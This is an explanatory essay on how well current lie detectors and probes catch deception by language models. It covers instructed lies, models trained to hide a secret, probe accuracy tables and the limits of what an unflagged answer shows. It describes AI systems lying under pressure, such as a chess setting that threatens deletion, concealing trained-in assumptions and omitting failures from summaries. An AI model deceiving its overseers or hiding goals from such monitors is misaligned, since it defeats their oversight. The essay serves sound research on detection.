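The easiest way to get a false statement is to put the model in a role that calls for one. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a widely used test of honesty, in which the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it also wrote "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". MASK would label the answer dishonest, but it reads like fiction, and writing a character's lie is not lying. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often answered that an AI safety researcher had.

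An instruction can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very difficult to make the model say otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case its false answer was sincere.

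Detectors that work on instructed lies may fail on spontaneous ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.98 on a mixture of the two. It separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely distinguished spontaneous lies from truthful answers. *Rift* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a probe trained on English lies, which had a perfect AUC in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. However, those lies were also responses to prompts that asked for them, so the result does not show whether the probe would detect spontaneous lies.

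Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, got models to lie mostly through pressure and temptation instead of direct orders. In one of their 12 settings, the model played chess after reading that it would be deleted if its rating rose too high. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using half of the types of lie. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Training on one type mainly improved detection of types that looked similar, such as two kinds of pretended inability.

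The labels were again a problem. About 25% of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, and the researchers find even their best labels hard to trust. In one setting, a star marked the supposedly correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Models often chose a wrong starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. The researchers counted this as a lie, but they acknowledge that the model may have had no access to the real reason for its choice.

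### Models trained to lie

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a defect to study. For lie detection, they might train a model to have a secret and deny it. This seems closer to the real concern, since the conversation contains no instruction to lie. But the training may produce a reflexive denial in a model that doesn't believe the denial is false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

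The researchers therefore trained 13 new models, using two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. Some assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, these models use feminine endings, which suggests that the assumption affects more than their denials. On unfamiliar tasks like this, the gender models acted on the assumption 60% of the time in one Qwen version and 78% in the other.

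The table shows the median balanced accuracy of four detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers not flagged. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe like Goldowsky-Dill's | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
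| Language model that reads the written reasoning | not given here | 0.82 |

The last detector's result is partly circular. To be sure the models were lying, the researchers kept only conversations in which the written reasoning revealed the secret, and this detector reads that reasoning. The problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Any collection of verified lies leaves out those nobody knows how to verify. Smith and colleagues similarly object that using written reasoning as ground truth would label as honest every deception the model did not write down.

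Training explains only part of the poor results. The linear probe also scored about 0.5 when an ordinary model was instructed to keep the user's gender secret, so it seems unsuited to this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so training probably did make the lies harder for that probe to detect. The trained models learned from the transcripts of an instructed model, and a goal that arose by accident during training might look different inside the model.

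Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 contest, tested detectors on ten unseen sets of answers from AI models that had been trained or instructed to lie. EleutherAI, a research group, reports in its *aletheia retrospective* that all five linear probes it tested ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar set. A developer who relied on such a probe to detect an unfamiliar kind of lie could be worse off than without one.

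### Probes in a system card

Developers already use these detectors on their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with their release in June, describes probes for dishonesty and several other concerns. Anthropic ran them on every transcript during most of the later stages of training and treated high scores as leads to investigate. A program based on Claude sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and staff read the most worrying ones.

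Anthropic also used a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent things, and that a description alone shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about that concept. In the card's summary, however, Anthropic states that when Mythos 5 takes reckless actions, analyses of its internals indicate that it is aware they are transgressive. This is a claim about what the model believes, so it needs more support than the descriptions alone can give.

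A better check is to compare what a model says with a record of what it did. Smith and colleagues favour studying models that take actions, because a model's actions can contradict its words. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model sees a coding session in which something has gone wrong, such as a failed test, and has to summarise the work. If the summary leaves out the failure, the record proves the summary is misleading. But the model may have overlooked the failure, and Anthropic acknowledges there is no clear line between ignoring a mistake and missing it.

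### A flag and a silence

A flag is evidence that an answer resembles those the detector was trained to label deceptive. That is a reason to read the transcript and look for corroboration, and it can be useful even if the detector is responding to misbehaviour in general. If the detector doesn't flag an answer, a developer can conclude that the model is honest only if the detection rate is high for the kind of lie the model might be telling. Nobody has measured that rate for a goal that a model conceals on its own initiative.

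If Cooney and colleagues' probes flagged 1% of the honest answers in the tests, the same share as for ordinary answers, their balanced accuracies imply the following detection rates and likelihood ratios.

| Probe and kind of lie | Detection rate | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, instructed lies | 71% | 71 | 0.29 |
| Linear probe, models trained to lie | 5% | 5 | 0.96 |
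| "Did you lie?" probe, instructed lies | 63% | 63 | 0.37 |
| "Did you lie?" probe, models trained to lie | 31% | 31 | 0.70 |

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal. If the linear probe does not flag the denial, that chance falls to 3% using the detection rate for instructed lies, but only to 9.6% using the rate for trained liars. If the probe does flag it, the chance rises to 89% or 36%, respectively. A flag is therefore worth investigating even at the lower detection rate, but at that rate the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the model is telling the truth.

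If the linear probe flagged 5% of honest denials instead of 1%, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that it flagged lies only 1.8 times as often as honest denials. Developers can estimate the false positive rate more easily than the detection rate, because honest answers are easier to collect than lies. For example, Cooney and colleagues asked the models with a secret about gender whether they knew the user's age or hair colour, which the models had no reason to lie about.

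Running a detector on more transcripts does not show how many lies it misses. Suppose staff investigate every flag in 3,000 independent transcripts and find no lies. By the 3/n rule, lies that the detector can catch occur in at most about 0.1% of transcripts. If the detector catches 71% of lies, up to 0.14% of transcripts could contain one. If it catches only 5%, the figure could be 2%, or about 60 of the 3,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

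Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has a hidden goal". They think detectors could more plausibly help as one auditing tool among several. A developer who reports that a detector found nothing should therefore also report which kinds of lie the detector has caught in tests, and how often.
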